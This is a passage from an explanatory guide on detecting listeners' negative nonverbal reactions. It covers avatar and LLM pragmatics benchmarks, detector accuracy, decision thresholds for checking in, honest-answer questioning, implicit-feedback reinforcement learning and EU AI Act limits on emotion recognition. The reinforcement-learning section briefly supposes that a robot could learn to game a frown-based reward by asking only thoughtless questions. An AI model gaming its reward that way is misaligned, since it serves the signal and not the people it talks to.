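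An AI judge scored each reply from −3 to 3 on how well it addressed what each cue conveyed. A score of zero meant an ordinary reply that fit the conversation when no special response was needed.

| Avatar | Overall quality of the reply | Purpose of the words | Face | Gaze | Head movements | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 2.03 | 0.79 | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Tavus | 1.85 | 1.24 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
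| Vidu | 1.66 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| CyberVerse | 1.64 | 0.74 | −0.03 | −0.13 | −0.21 | −0.23 |
| OpenAvatarChat | 1.56 | 0.72 | −0.20 | −0.17 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| D-ID | 1.55 | −0.10 | −0.32 | −0.34 | −0.35 | −0.32 |
| bitHuman | 1.43 | 0.83 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Open-LLM-VTuber | 1.36 | 0.69 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.20 |
| EmpaAva | 1.01 | 0.66 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −0.28 | −0.26 |

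All nine avatars looked and sounded fairly good, and eight usually responded sensibly to the speaker's purpose. None averaged above zero on any visual cue, but the averages were only slightly negative, so the typical reply was closer to unremarkable than offensive.

Pan and colleagues had not yet checked the AI judge against human ratings. They also did not have people reply to the clips for comparison, and a human listener might score close to zero too. The test measures only replies, so it can't distinguish an avatar that missed a frown from one that detected it and said the wrong thing.

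*Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, June 2026) compares models with people, but it uses text instead of video. One person says something and the other responds without words, which is written as "..." for silence, an emoji for a facial expression, or an action in brackets. In one example, someone asks for help moving house at the weekend and gets "..." in reply. The model has to choose the best of five interpretations, in this case that the other person is indirectly refusing. For comparison, Eo and Lim also tested indirect answers in words, such as "Oh, my legs hurt."

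| | Indirect answer in words | Nonverbal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Six students | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| GPT-o3 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Llama 70B | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.46 |

Guessing would score 0.20. The models did worst on silence, averaging 0.45, compared with 0.51 on emoji and 0.67 on actions. A few worked examples in the prompt helped the larger models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered most models' scores, and GPT-4o's fell by more than 0.3.

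More than half of the errors that Eo and Lim analysed were vague descriptions, such as "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it." That description is accurate, and in real life it might be the wisest thing to say about a silence. It counted as wrong because the instructions asked for the underlying intent and told the models to assume that both people were engaging faithfully in the conversation. The students had the same instructions and usually chose the intended meaning, so the models did miss something. But the test gives credit for confident interpretations of silences that, outside the test, may mean only that someone is thinking.

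All these models are old as of December 2026, and newer ones may well do better. But a higher score would still not address the harder part of the problem, which is noticing a silence and deciding that it is a response. A person had already done both before typing the silence into the prompt, whereas in a video call the system has to do them itself.

### Judging an accuracy claim

Anyone who is offered a detector, or a paper about one, can learn most of what they need from four questions:

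1. Who decided that a reaction was negative? If outside raters did, the score describes how well the detector matches their impressions. If the researchers planted errors, ask whether they checked that people noticed and minded them.
2. How common were negative reactions in the test, and how common will they be in use? Ask for the hit rate and the number of false alarms per hour, and compare the accuracy with that of a program that always gives the commoner answer.
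3. Were the people in the test absent from the training data? Dividing clips at random is not enough. Ask for results person by person and group by group, because a good average can include people for whom the detector is worse than guessing.
4. Was the behaviour natural? Acted confusion, GIFs and reactions to a dropped cup are easier to detect than a polite listener's doubts about a suggestion.

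Suppose a company claims that its program detects frustrated customers with 90% accuracy, meaning that it flags 90% of frustrated moments and 10% of the others. In a call centre where customers are frustrated in 50 of every 1,000 moments, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about a third of its alarms would be right. A program that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy, 95%, because it would be right about the 950 moments without frustration.

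Now suppose the company tested the program on the same customers it was trained on, and that with new customers it flags only 60% of frustrated moments and 30% of other moments. It would then raise 30 correct alarms and 285 false ones, so about one alarm in ten would be correct.

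## Checking a suspected reaction and deciding what to do

After the pause and the "sure", the first colleague suspects that the second doesn't want the Saturday shift. The first could carry on, since the second probably doesn't mind. In the earlier example, a negative reaction was only 43% likely after a look away. Waiting may bring evidence with a different cause, such as the second colleague asking around for a swap, but the rota may go out first. Asking can settle the matter in seconds if the second colleague answers honestly.

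Rephrasing helps a listener who is confused or dislikes the wording. Changing course means changing the request, for example by offering Sunday instead. Stopping avoids further upsetting someone who is clearly distressed, but the speaker gives up their original goal.

### What the listener is reacting to

The right choice depends on what caused the reaction. If the colleague is annoyed because they don't want to work on Saturday, kinder wording won't change that. The speaker can offer something in return or look for someone else.

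If the colleague is annoyed by how they were asked, they may be happy to work overtime but resent being asked in front of the whole office. An apology would help, whereas withdrawing the request would mean they lose the overtime. Truman State University's guide mentions other problems of manner, such as talking for too long or not letting a bored partner change the subject. A speaker can fix these without taking back what they said.

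If the colleague is annoyed about the lorry outside or an email, the speaker doesn't need to change the request. The speaker can carry on, or raise the matter later if the colleague seems too distracted to think about it.

Timing helps tell these causes apart. A scowl that began before the request probably has another cause. The speaker can also change one thing at a time, for example by asking again in private and then more politely. If the colleague still hesitates, the shift itself is more likely to be the problem. Neither test is conclusive, because someone who disliked the speaker's tone may stay annoyed for a while even after it changes.

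UCLA Anderson Review describes experiments with nearly 2,500 participants in which phrases such as "I see your point" made people more willing to engage with someone who held an opposing view. Wikipedia editors who opened discussions in this style were also less likely to face personal attacks later, though polite editors may propose less provocative changes. The recommended style includes hedges such as "partly true", which may leave a listener unsure whether the speaker disagrees.

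### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the listener has reacted badly. If the listener hasn't, acting is worse than doing nothing by an amount C, the cost of acting needlessly. If the listener has, acting is better than doing nothing by an amount B, the benefit of acting when it is warranted. Acting is worthwhile on average when the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost:

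pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the rule is to act when

**p > C / (C + B)**

If C and B are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the benefit is nine times the cost, it is 10%.

Doctors have long had the same rule for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. They note that doctors' actual thresholds often differ from the calculated ones, and that the answer depends on how the decision-maker weighs benefits against harms. In a conversation, the benefits and harms may fall on different people. The speaker suffers much of the awkwardness of asking, while the colleague loses the Saturday if the speaker doesn't ask, so a speaker who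 considers only the effects on themselves will ask too rarely.

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* adds asking as a third option. His program LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was low, opened the calendar if high, and asked the user if in between. Pauker and Kassirer had derived two similar thresholds for doctors in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), under which a doctor should order a test only when the probability of disease lies between them.

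### A cheap check-in

The table applies this to the Saturday shift with invented numbers. Each number is how much worse a choice is than the best choice in the same column.

| | Colleague doesn't mind | Colleague minds |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the "sure" | 0 | 4 |
| Ask, and get an honest answer | 1 | 1 |
| Withdraw the request | 6 | 0 |

Compared with accepting the "sure", asking is worse by 1 if the colleague doesn't mind and better by 3 if they do, so asking is better than accepting once the probability p that they mind exceeds 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Withdrawing the request without asking is best only when p exceeds 83%, where its expected loss, 6(1 − p), falls below that of asking.

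If the colleague looks away, there is a 43% chance that they mind, so the speaker should ask. If the colleague's gaze stays steady, the chance is 11%, so the speaker should accept the "sure". Among the close friends in the earlier example, even a look away raises the chance only to 14%, so asking isn't worthwhile. In the tense meeting, the chance is 75% after a look away and 33% after a steady gaze, so the speaker should ask in both cases and doesn't need to watch the colleague's eyes.

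These results depend heavily on whether the colleague answers honestly. Suppose only half of the colleagues who mind would admit it. When the colleague minds, the average loss from asking is then 3, because half the time the speaker asks and still ends up with a resentful colleague. The gain over accepting falls from 3 to 1, and the threshold for asking rises to 50%. A look away would no longer justify the question, so it helps to ask in a way that gets honest answers.

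### A true but unwelcome point

Suppose the first colleague has found a mistake in the second's budget, which goes to a client tomorrow. The second colleague looks away as the first explains the mistake. Should the first colleague drop the subject?

Suppose correcting the budget is worth 20 units. A colleague who isn't upset would correct it, so dropping the subject loses 20. An upset colleague would correct it only one time in ten, for an average value of 2, and pressing on would also do 5 units of damage to the relationship. Dropping the subject with an upset colleague therefore avoids an average loss of 3. Dropping it is the better choice only if the probability that the colleague is upset exceeds 20/(20 + 3), or about 87%.

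The 43% after a look away and the 75% in the tense meeting are both well below the confidence needed to drop the subject. An observer who felt 95% sure after counting four overlapping cues as independent would have dropped it.

If an upset colleague would correct the budget half the time, pressing on would be worth 10 minus 5. Dropping the subject would then do harm even if the colleague were certainly upset, so B would be negative. The formula applies only when B is positive, so the speaker first has to check that acting would help someone who has reacted badly.

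There is usually a less drastic option than giving up. For example, waiting until after lunch still gets the client a correct budget. If waiting loses 1 when the colleague is fine and gains 4 when they aren't, the chance that they aren't fine only has to exceed 20% for waiting to be worthwhile.

### Getting an informative answer

"Is Saturday all right?" is a poor check because, like the original request, it encourages a yes. "Does that make sense?" has the same problem. According to *Tool*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, patients often say yes to "Do you understand?" because they wrongly think they do or are embarrassed to admit they don't. The agency recommends "teach-back", in which patients explain in their own words what they need to know or do.

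The *Teach Back Guide* (2025) advises clinicians to make clear that they are checking their own explanation, not testing the patient, and to ask questions that start with "what" or "how". This can take as little as one or two minutes. After explaining the holiday rota for four minutes, the speaker could say, "I may have made that sound complicated. How would you explain it to someone who missed it?"

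A good paraphrase shows that the listener has understood, but not that they agree or are comfortable. A colleague could explain a new rota perfectly and still hate it, so the speaker also has to ask about objections.

People are more likely to voice an objection if they believe they are allowed to. In *How to Phrase Your Questions When You Need Honest Answers*, Yip and Schweitzer (2025) recommend agreeing on honesty at the start of a conversation. They describe a crisis negotiator in Philadelphia who routinely asks people whether they want him to be honest with them, and they always say yes. For the Saturday shift, permission to refuse is more convincing with a true reason, such as "Two other people have offered, so it's fine to say no."

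The wording of the question also matters. In *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018), 101 people each played a hiring manager at a consulting firm. The managers knew that junior staff had sued the firm and were still complaining, and expected a $1 bonus if the candidate took the job. The candidate, who was working for the researchers, asked about the firm's culture in one of three ways.

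| Question | What it assumes | Managers who admitted the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| What can you tell me about the current culture? | Nothing | 12% |
| HR hasn't received any major complaints since the lawsuit, right? | No problem | 39% |
| How many major complaints has HR received since the lawsuit? | A problem | 100% |

Open questions are not always the best, since the most open one let managers talk about free coffee and "Casual Jeans Fridays" instead of problems. A speaker can ask an open question that assumes a problem, such as "What would make Saturday difficult for you?" In a similar example from Yip and Schweitzer, an analyst asks a project leader what concerns she has about having him on her team.

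But the 100% is only a hit rate. Every manager had complaints to admit, so the experiment couldn't measure how often such a question makes people report a problem that doesn't exist. Minson and colleagues cite an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus that gives some reason to worry about this. She showed people a film of a car and asked some of them how fast it was going when it passed the barn. A week later, those people were more likely than the others to remember a barn, though the film had none. A colleague who hears "What's bothering you about Saturday?" may likewise name a problem they didn't have. The managers were also hiding facts about a company, and people may admit such facts more readily than they admit resenting a request.

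The person's first answer may also be incomplete. *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* reports that patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, but an opening question such as "What can I do for you today?" often draws only one. Similarly, the colleague who mentions a football match may also be tired of always being the one asked.

### Showing in words that one has listened

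Once the colleague answers, the original speaker should show in words that they are listening, since nods are easy to fake. Collins points out that people also sometimes mistake honest listening for pretence, so even attentive listeners benefit from responding in words.

UCLA Anderson Review gives three forms this can take: paraphrasing, referring back to something the person said earlier, and asking a follow-up question. If the colleague says their son has a match, the speaker might reply, "So the morning is the problem. Would a two o'clock start work?" The reply shows that the speaker heard and lets the colleague correct any misunderstanding.

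The article also suggests that speakers ask whether what they just said made sense, which is the kind of question the health agency warns against. Its other suggestion is to ask for the listener's opinion, a question that is harder to answer with a polite "yes".

### Polite answers

People may hold back criticism when the person asking is the one they would be criticizing. Reeves and Nass (1996) give the example of an author who phones a reader to ask about the author's own book and hears that it was fine, while a different caller might hear something less flattering. They also found that people rated a computer's performance higher when that computer asked the questions than when another one did.

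People may still be more polite to a human. In an experiment by Aharoni and Fridlund (2006), participants tried harder to appease or defer to an interviewer they believed was human than to one they believed was a computer. Both findings predate modern chatbots, so neither shows how frank people are with current assistants. But a company that wants honest opinions of its assistant has reason to do more than have the assistant ask for them. It can't rely on faces instead, because users often show no reaction to a robot's mistakes.

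### What asking costs

A question can cause the discomfort it was meant to detect. In Au and colleagues' telephone experiment, an American questioned some students' pronunciation of "cub" and asked others about the product. The first group rated their embarrassment at 31 out of 100 before the call and 51 afterwards, while the second group's rating rose only from 34 to 38. The first group also lost some confidence in their English. An observer who saw their faces after the question could easily have taken their embarrassment as proof that the question was needed.

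The researchers advise pretending to understand and waiting for the context to clarify the meaning, unless a misunderstanding could be serious. They acknowledge that learners then miss a chance to correct their pronunciation. They also suggest that an apology might make asking for clarification less embarrassing, but did not test this.

Saying "You seem upset" may be less risky than it sounds. *Emotional Acknowledgment* (Berg and Zlatev, 2021) reports six studies in which people trusted someone more for acknowledging another person's emotion. Trust rose even when the speaker mistook a positive emotion for a negative one, but not when they made the opposite mistake. If the colleague might be reluctant, "You don't look keen" is therefore a safer guess than "Great, you look pleased". However, participants in some of the studies were watching actors in a break room, according to Stanford's *All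 the Feels*, and onlookers may admire a remark that the recipient finds intrusive.

Who makes the remark may also matter. *Getting to the Heart of the Conflict* reports an experiment in which 306 teams of three negotiated over matters such as hiring. Teams expressed negative emotions less intensely when their leader acknowledged members' emotions, but acknowledgment from a peer made no difference. The experiment measured what people expressed, so the leaders may have calmed their teams or only made them more guarded.

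Asking may do less social harm than people expect. The researcher Einav Hart thinks fears about sensitive questions are exaggerated, and that asking them in the right way can bring people closer (Medical Xpress, 2023). In an experiment by Minson and colleagues, managers thought no less of candidates whose questions assumed a problem. But in another of their experiments, people judged a questioner more harshly for asking assertively about uncommon behaviour. Someone who was only thinking may react badly to "What's upsetting you?" because it assumes a problem.

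Asking also interrupts the user. Horvitz points out that an unwanted offer of help is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so a program should be more certain that the user wants help before offering it. LookOut therefore gave users time to read an email before it offered help, and waited longer when the email was longer. If a user didn't answer its question, the program withdrew the question, but it waited longer before doing so if it detected "hmm" or "uh".

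Only about 8% of the alarms from Cao and colleagues' detector correctly identified an attempt to correct the robot, so a robot that checked in at every alarm would usually interrupt people needlessly. Under the assumptions in the Saturday example, asking is worthwhile only when the suspicion has more than a 25% chance of being right, so a robot with that detector should not stop to ask each time.

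## Turning reactions into a training signal

An ambiguous frown may not justify interrupting anyone, but a developer can save it and study it with thousands of others. If people frown more often after one kind of reply than another, the developer can train the system to give that kind less often. Researchers call such reactions implicit feedback because people don't intend them as ratings.

The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The system tries different actions and receives a number, called the reward signal, for each one. Training makes the actions with higher numbers more likely.

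### Why supporters want to use reactions

People soon tire of giving explicit ratings. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), museum visitors trained a game character by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. They gave plenty of feedback early on and much less later, as people had in previous studies. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) argue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* that button presses and feedback forms don't scale. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that asking for feedback can also disrupt the conversation.

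Reactions are plentiful and immediate, and they take no effort. People scowl at robot vacuum cleaners and tell off automatic doors whether or not the machine is learning from them. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, conclude that a robot could learn from these reactions without any extra work from the user. They expect a minute of reactions to contain less information than a minute of deliberate teaching, and to be harder to interpret, so they don't think reactions are better than ratings.

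Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, make a more ambitious case, imagining a home assistant that notices a frustrated tone and learns not to repeat whatever caused it. They also point out that some goals, such as making drawings people like, can't be scored without people. They argue that an AI system motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely to act against human interests, but this is true only as far as people's expressions match their interests.

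### From a reaction to a reward

Training on reactions takes four steps:

1. Record people's reactions, with the time of each, alongside a log of what the system did.
2. Work out which act each reaction was a response to.
3. Turn the reaction into a number, such as −1 for a frown.
4. Train the system to act in ways that earn higher numbers.

The second step, credit assignment, is working out which action caused the reaction. Suppose a voice assistant apologises for a lost parcel, refuses a refund and offers a voucher, and the customer frowns as the offer ends. People need time to react, so the frown may be a response to the refusal rather than the voucher.

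TAMER, a method for training software agents on human feedback, handles this by estimating how long people take to respond. If f(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, an act that took place between a and b seconds before the feedback gets this share of the credit or blame:

**credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b**

Suppose each of the assistant's three acts takes one second, and 20% of customers' reactions come within a second, 60% after one to two seconds, and 20% after two to three seconds. A frown scored as −1 then adds −0.2 to the voucher's score, −0.6 to the refusal's and −0.2 to the apology's. Some of that blame is misplaced, but other customers will hear the same apology followed by a refund, and few of them will frown. Over many conversations, most of the blame should end up on the refusal.

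A curve like this doesn't allow for reactions that come early. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, reactions were likely to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it, since people could see some events coming. A listener may likewise wince halfway through a sentence because they realise where it is going. The curve also divides responsibility for every frown among the system's own acts, even if the customer was frowning at a lorry.

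The simplest approach to the third step is a fixed rule that rewards smiles and penalises frowns, but such a rule can also penalise concentration. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026), people answered questions from a robot and from a human. Expressions classed as "sad" or "disgust" often occurred when the participants were concentrating on a question or thinking of an answer. A robot trained with a rule that penalises these expressions might learn to ask only questions that need no thought.

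### Learning what a reaction means

Cui and colleagues learned what reactions mean from situations in which they already knew what people wanted, rather than using a fixed rule. Their 17 participants, mostly computer science students, watched a bus drive around a grid on a screen. The bus earned $6 for picking up a passenger, lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and lost $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants began with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease the bus for each of three sessions, and kept what was left at the end, so they had a reason to care how the bus did. The bus switched at random between seeking passengers, roadblocks and parked cars. The researchers told participants that their reactions were being recorded for research, but not that any system would learn from them.

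Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the participants' faces alongside a version of the game that hid which object was which, and ranked the three objects by value. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, they averaged 0.21. The best scored 0.57 and was the only one who clearly beat chance.

The researchers then trained a neural network on measurements of facial movement and head motion to predict whether the bus had just gained $6, lost $1 or lost $5. They evaluated it in three ways:

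- On sessions held back from training, with the same 17 people, the network ranked the objects better than chance.
- Ten new people watched a bus that revised its beliefs about the objects' values from their faces as it drove. In nine of the ten sessions it did better than a bus driving at random, but in only three did it become fairly sure that passengers were the most valuable.
- Fourteen of the original participants watched a robot arm sort cans from other objects. When the researchers averaged the network's scores over all the viewers, its ranking of eight arm movements correlated at 0.70 with the correct one.

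The live test was informal. The researchers ran it in friends' homes during the COVID-19 pandemic and didn't pay the participants, which may have weakened their reactions.

People smiled often, but their smiles had little to do with whether the bus had gained or lost money. Frowns tended to begin about a second and a half after a loss. Reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked much alike, so the faces may have shown that there was a loss but not how large it was.

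The experiment shows that a system can learn something from reactions nobody intended as feedback. But it was an easy case, because participants had money at stake, had nothing else to look at, and were watching a bus, so they had no reason to hide their reactions out of politeness. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people outside the laboratory are often busy with other tasks.

### Faces and key presses in a museum

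Li and colleagues collected far more data at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 each spent up to 15 minutes training a character in a version of Super Mario Bros. The software used TAMER to learn which actions the visitor would reward, and chose those actions. Some visitors saw a leaderboard comparing their character with those of relatives or friends in the same room. The researchers told some visitors that their facial expressions would help to train the character, but only the key presses did.

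The researchers then trained a neural network on two seconds of video around each of about 207,000 key presses to predict from the visitor's face whether they had pressed the key for good behaviour or the one for bad. The table gives its accuracy on visitors who were not in the training data. Guessing would score about 50%.

| | Not told that faces count | Told that faces count |
|---|---|---|
| No leaderboard | 66% | 70% |
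| Leaderboard | 73% | 78% |

This is better than most detectors do with strangers, partly because the key presses had already established that a reaction had occurred, so the network only had to classify it as one of two kinds. The visitors had also just judged the character's behaviour, and about half of them had been told to show that judgement on their faces.

Li and colleagues tested whether the character could have learned from faces by replaying the recorded games and replacing each key press with the network's prediction. With the most accurate predictions, the character scored about 10, compared with about 20 when every press was correctly labelled good or bad. In the other three groups, it did only slightly better than with random feedback. In these simulations, the character still met situations from the recorded games, which the original key presses had shaped. The game score is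 also an imperfect measure of success, since some visitors went on to teach the character to collect mushrooms, which earned no points.

### Drawings

Jaques and colleagues (2018) used people's facial expressions to train Sketch RNN, a system that draws simple pictures of things like cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. They then tested it with new people. In a pilot, seven people rated a total of 30 sketches. Ratings correlated positively with contentment (.58) and amusement (.55), and negatively with concentration (−.58) and sadness (−.41).

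The researchers then recorded the webcam expressions of 28 people looking at 334 sketches and compared each person's expressions with that person's average. One neural network learned to predict the expressions a sketch would produce, and another learned to adjust the drawing system's internal representation of a sketch so that the predicted reaction improved.

In a blind comparison, 79 people preferred the trained system's sketches 2,843 times and the original system's 1,770 times, or about 62% to 38%. This is good evidence because the researchers asked people which sketch they liked instead of only checking whether they smiled more. In a separate test with 76 people, the trained system's sketches also produced significantly more amusement and less sadness.

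The system learned even though people's reactions were very noisy. People smiled at the idea of an AI that draws and at their own faces on the webcam, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble. Sadness also increased as people saw more sketches, so the same expression could mean something different later in a session. But credit assignment was easy because people looked at finished drawings rather than a stream of actions. Some of the original sketches were also so poor that even a weak signal could separate them from recognisable animals.

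### Conversations

An assistant may make dozens of remarks in a conversation before anyone gives a rating. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) combines one rating per conversation with the listener's facial expressions. The data came from 1,656 recorded video calls between pairs of people. The calls averaged 31 minutes, and afterward each person rated how positive or negative they felt.

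Their reward model takes the text of a conversation as input and gives every remark a score. The researchers trained it to make the scores add up to the final rating, and to make each score close to 1 if the listener's face looked positive and close to 0 otherwise. They then used the reward model to train Llama 2, a language model, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

Crowd workers read conversations and judged which of several possible replies met each of eight criteria. The table gives the percentage of replies that met each criterion, for three of the eight.

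| Model | Positive | Would use again | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 | 27 | 28 | 80 |
| Trained with final ratings only | 16 | 11 | 69 |
| Trained with faces only | 25 | 26 | 90 |
| Trained with both | 44 | 42 | 81 |

Training on faces alone made the model worse on five of the eight criteria, and on all eight when the researchers used a second set of conversations. Combining faces with ratings made it better than the original on nearly every criterion. Faces may be more useful for dividing up a rating than for replacing it. But the researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The listeners were also reacting to other people, not to the model, and the researchers didn't record anyone's reactions to the new model's replies.

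A follow-up, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), uses a language model to divide the final rating among the individual remarks. The model receives the transcript, the rating, and descriptions of the listener's gaze, nods, smiles, pitch and apparent emotions. It gives each remark a positive, negative or zero score, and the scores must add up to the rating. Human judges preferred the results to those of earlier methods. However, the recordings contain no report of how the listener felt after each remark, so the individual scores can't be checked against one.

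### Where the work has gone since

Recent projects have used several kinds of implicit feedback. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on signals decoded from people's brain activity. The arm performed about as well as when it was trained on a detailed hand-written reward. *Why the face?* used a neck-worn camera that films the face from below the chin. Its detector worked especially well with people whose reactions were in its training data. *REACT* (2024) released two datasets that pair people's reactions to robots with their explicit ratings, and found preliminary evidence that interpreting a reaction requires knowing what happened earlier in the interaction.

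Other researchers look for implicit feedback in what users type. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots to learn from signs such as the sentiment of users' messages and the length of the conversation. Because they used stored conversations, they could test a chatbot before releasing it and try new reward rules on old data. Liu and colleagues found that using the content of people's feedback in chatbot logs helped a model with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) suggests that such conversations have had little use in training because researchers lacked an effective way to learn from them.

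The reaction chosen as the reward can change what a system learns, even when people detect it. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put a small talking robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days and over 1,400 encounters. The robot had six speaking styles, which combined slow, normal or fast speech with brief or detailed wording, and it gradually used whichever style earned the most reward more often. The researchers tried three rewards. One was based on users' ratings, and the other two on the votes of three of the researchers, who watched on camera.

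| Reward | Style the robot used most | Style with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| User rated the robot 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal and detailed | Normal and brief (63%) |
| Conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye | Normal and brief | Normal and brief (39%) |
| At least two exchanges | Slow and brief | Fast and detailed (60%) |

Fast, detailed speech led to at least two exchanges as often as any other style, but in eight tries it never led to a thank-you or a goodbye. A developer could reasonably have taken either outcome as a sign of a good conversation.

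Several recent spoken-dialogue projects don't use live reactions as a reward. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, argue that behavioural statistics and timing measures are too superficial to be reliable rewards, and train a reward model on annotated conversations instead. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses automatic scores, including one for how closely the emotion in the system's voice matches that in a human recording. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) rewards a system for improving the emotions of a simulated user.

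Companies reveal less about their methods. Hume AI, which sells voice assistants, has advertised its assistant as trained on human reactions to favour expressions of happiness and satisfaction. Its *Publications* page lists many studies of emotional expression and a dataset of 945 two-person conversations in five languages, but none of the summaries there describes using reactions as a reward, or explains how the training works or how much it helps.

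### How random error slows learning

Suppose an assistant can give two kinds of reply, and people react badly to 40% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The developer doesn't know this and has only a detector's flags to go on. Let p be the true rate of negative reactions, h the detector's hit rate and f its false-alarm rate. The share of replies that the detector flags is then:

**flagged rate = hp + f(1 − p) = f + (h − f)p**

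In a study by Janssens and colleagues, people who watched silent clips of robot conversations had a hit rate of about 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.41. A detector with those rates would flag 44.6% of the first kind of reply (0.41 + 0.09 × 0.40) and 41.9% of the second, reducing the real difference of 30 percentage points to 2.7.

The worse kind of reply still gets flagged more often whenever h is greater than f, because the flagged rate then rises with p. With enough data, the system will learn to prefer the better kind.

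The amount of data depends on the flagged rates of the two kinds of reply, q₁ and q₂. For a test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of replies of each kind is roughly:

**n = 7.85 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)²**

| Detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flagged rates | Replies needed of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 40% and 10% | About 30 |
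| Very good | 90% | 10% | 42% and 18% | About 55 |
| Looking away, in the earlier example | 60% | 20% | 36% and 24% | About 225 |
| People watching silent clips | 50% | 41% | 44.6% and 41.9% | About 5,300 |

A developer who knows h and f can recover the true rates by solving the first formula for p, which gives (flagged rate − f) / (h − f). This correction doesn't reduce the number of replies needed, because dividing by 0.09 makes both the difference and the chance variation 11 times larger.

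A chatbot with millions of users can quickly collect 5,300 replies, which is the best argument for learning from poor detectors. But Song and colleagues' robot had about 120 encounters a day, so it would need almost nine months to collect 5,300 for each of its six styles. Detecting smaller differences takes far more data. To distinguish a true rate of 40% from 35%, a perfect detector needs about 1,500 replies of each kind, and the weakest one in the table needs about 190,000. These figures assume that the flags are independent, so many reactions from one person count for less than the same number from different people.

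The calculation covers only random error, because it assumes that h and f are the same for both kinds of reply. If the false-alarm rate were four points higher for the better kind, perhaps because it took more thought to follow, the detector would flag it more often than the worse kind, and more data would not correct the order.

### What EU law allows

Collecting thousands of reactions requires recording many people, and the European Union's AI Act restricts what a developer may do with the recordings. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data come from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and include facial images.

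According to the Act's introductory text, detecting an obvious expression, such as a frown or a smile, isn't emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Logging a frown may therefore fall outside the definition, while treating it as a sign of annoyance falls inside. A system that turns frowns directly into −1 probably falls inside too, even though a developer might argue that it never infers an emotion, because the number is only useful as a measure of whether the person liked the reply, and the Act gives satisfaction as an example of an emotion. The European Commission's guidelines exclude the analysis of written text from the definition, so a chatbot can learn from the sentiment of typed messages without being an emotion recognition system.

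Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. If the Saturday request came up on a video call, the employer couldn't use an assistant that learned from how annoyed the colleague looked. The ban also covers a school's AI tutor that infers students' emotions from their faces. According to the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use such systems to track its employees' emotions, but the ban doesn't cover using them on customers. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, which would cover many university experiments.

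Where emotion recognition is legal, the Act classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category, and developers should check the current text of the Act before relying on the later date. The proposal left the ban unchanged. It also kept 2 August 2026 as the date from which anyone using an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. EU data protection law applies as well.

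People may react differently if they know that a system will learn from their faces. Cui and colleagues' participants didn't know this. When Li and colleagues told museum visitors that their expressions would help train the character, the visitors moved their mouths more.

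## How rewarding the absence of negative reactions goes wrong

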